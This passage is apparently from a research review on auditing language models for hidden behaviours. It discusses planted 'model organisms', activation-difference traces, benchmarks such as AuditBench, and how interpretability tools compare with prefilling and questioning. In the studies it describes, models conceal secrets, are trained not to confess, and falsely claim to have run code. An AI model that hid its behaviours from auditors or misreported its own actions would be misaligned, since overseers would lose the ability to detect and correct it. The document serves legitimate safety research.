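When the prompt asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling revealed the instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. White-box tools still helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using its secret, so there may be nothing for the tools to find. None of the tools worked well on the secret word.

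### Does narrow training leave unusually clear traces?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a model on one subject, whereas models ordinarily acquire their behaviours from a huge mixture of data. Critics therefore suspect that planted behaviours are unrealistically easy to read from activations.

The main evidence comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 33 model organisms and the original models on 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the planted behaviour, but the differences still revealed it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the differences translated into words such as "culinary". An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying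 the general purpose of the training as one that could only ask questions, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every training example concerns the same subject. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the effect, though some models then learned the behaviour less well. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft, where white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word, so they added ten times as much unrelated chat data. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) also reports that the behavioural changes from fine-tuning are concentrated along a dominant direction in the weight change.

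Mixing in unrelated data may not be a reliable solution. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about 1 billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the habit appeared about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the habit harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

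Two other methods had a clearer effect. Models were often harder to read when the researchers built the habit into the original chat training instead of adding it afterwards, and generally harder to read when they learned it by imitating another model's answers. The oracles were right in 10.8% of cases for habits built into the chat training and 16.3% for habits learned by imitation, compared with an average of 41.1% for all the directly trained models. SAEs gave too little valid signal to include in the main results. These tests used very small models, but they show that a tool's score can depend on the training method even when the behaviour is equally strong.

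Narrow training can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined two released sets of models and found that many had become worse at ordinary conversation. Among 19 of the models from the *Lottery* study, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A damaged model could therefore make a tool look worse than it is.

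It is unclear how much this matters for *AuditBench*, which acknowledges that narrow fine-tuning may make its models easier to audit. But Minder and colleagues found the traces by comparing an altered model with its original, while the white-box tools in *AuditBench* use only the altered model. The transcript training also included as many ordinary conversations as demonstrations. If the planted behaviours are still too easy to find, the poor SAE results are even more discouraging.

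Another problem, which Zhong and colleagues (2026) raise in *Pando*, is that an auditor that can ask unlimited questions may get the answer from the model directly, which makes it hard to tell what an interpretability tool adds. *AuditBench* partly deals with this by including a baseline with no tool, but a tool has little room to help on behaviours such as flattery, which the agent finds reliably just by chatting.

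### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a function that returns a random number and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The input names "max" and "min" evidently caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

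They collected many such cases and asked an agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The agent saw the conversation and could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs. None of these tools improved its predictions for either model in the main tests.

A weak auditor is unlikely to explain these findings. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 as the auditor and got similar results with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a causal link between them.

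This is evidence that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, but the task was also different. The agent had to predict the effect of a change rather than discover something hidden in the model, and it was not allowed to use steering or other interventions.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, had more success with natural behaviours by using further training as the test. They trained a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it more easily than one that doesn't. Qwen3.6 35B was known to claim falsely that it had run code. When trained on this behaviour with 5% of the trainable weights, it reached 64% of the score it got with all of them. For angry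 outbursts and recommending hard drugs, it reached 0%.

The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from ordinary Qwen3 14B. But the auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### What the scores mean for closed models

The claim that interpretability tools help auditors find planted behaviours is "qualified". The tools helped with the secret-knowledge models and on the easiest group in *AuditBench*, but not on models trained more strongly not to confess. The best questioning methods did better overall than the tools. Both studies have authors at Anthropic, which developed or promoted several of the tools, so those authors had little reason to want such modest results. Szablewski and colleagues, who appear to be unconnected to Anthropic, also found the tools' performance generally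 limited.

It is "untested" whether these tools help find behaviours that a closed model acquired in normal training. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic says it uses its agents to help audit Claude. But no one knows all of Claude's hidden behaviours, so no one can calculate how often the tools miss one. A success rate measured on Llama also may not apply to Claude, because the training methods differ.

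The most successful tools in *AuditBench* don't need the model's weights or activations, but they do need more than an ordinary chat interface, such as a way to make the model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation. A company could give outside auditors this access while keeping its weights private.
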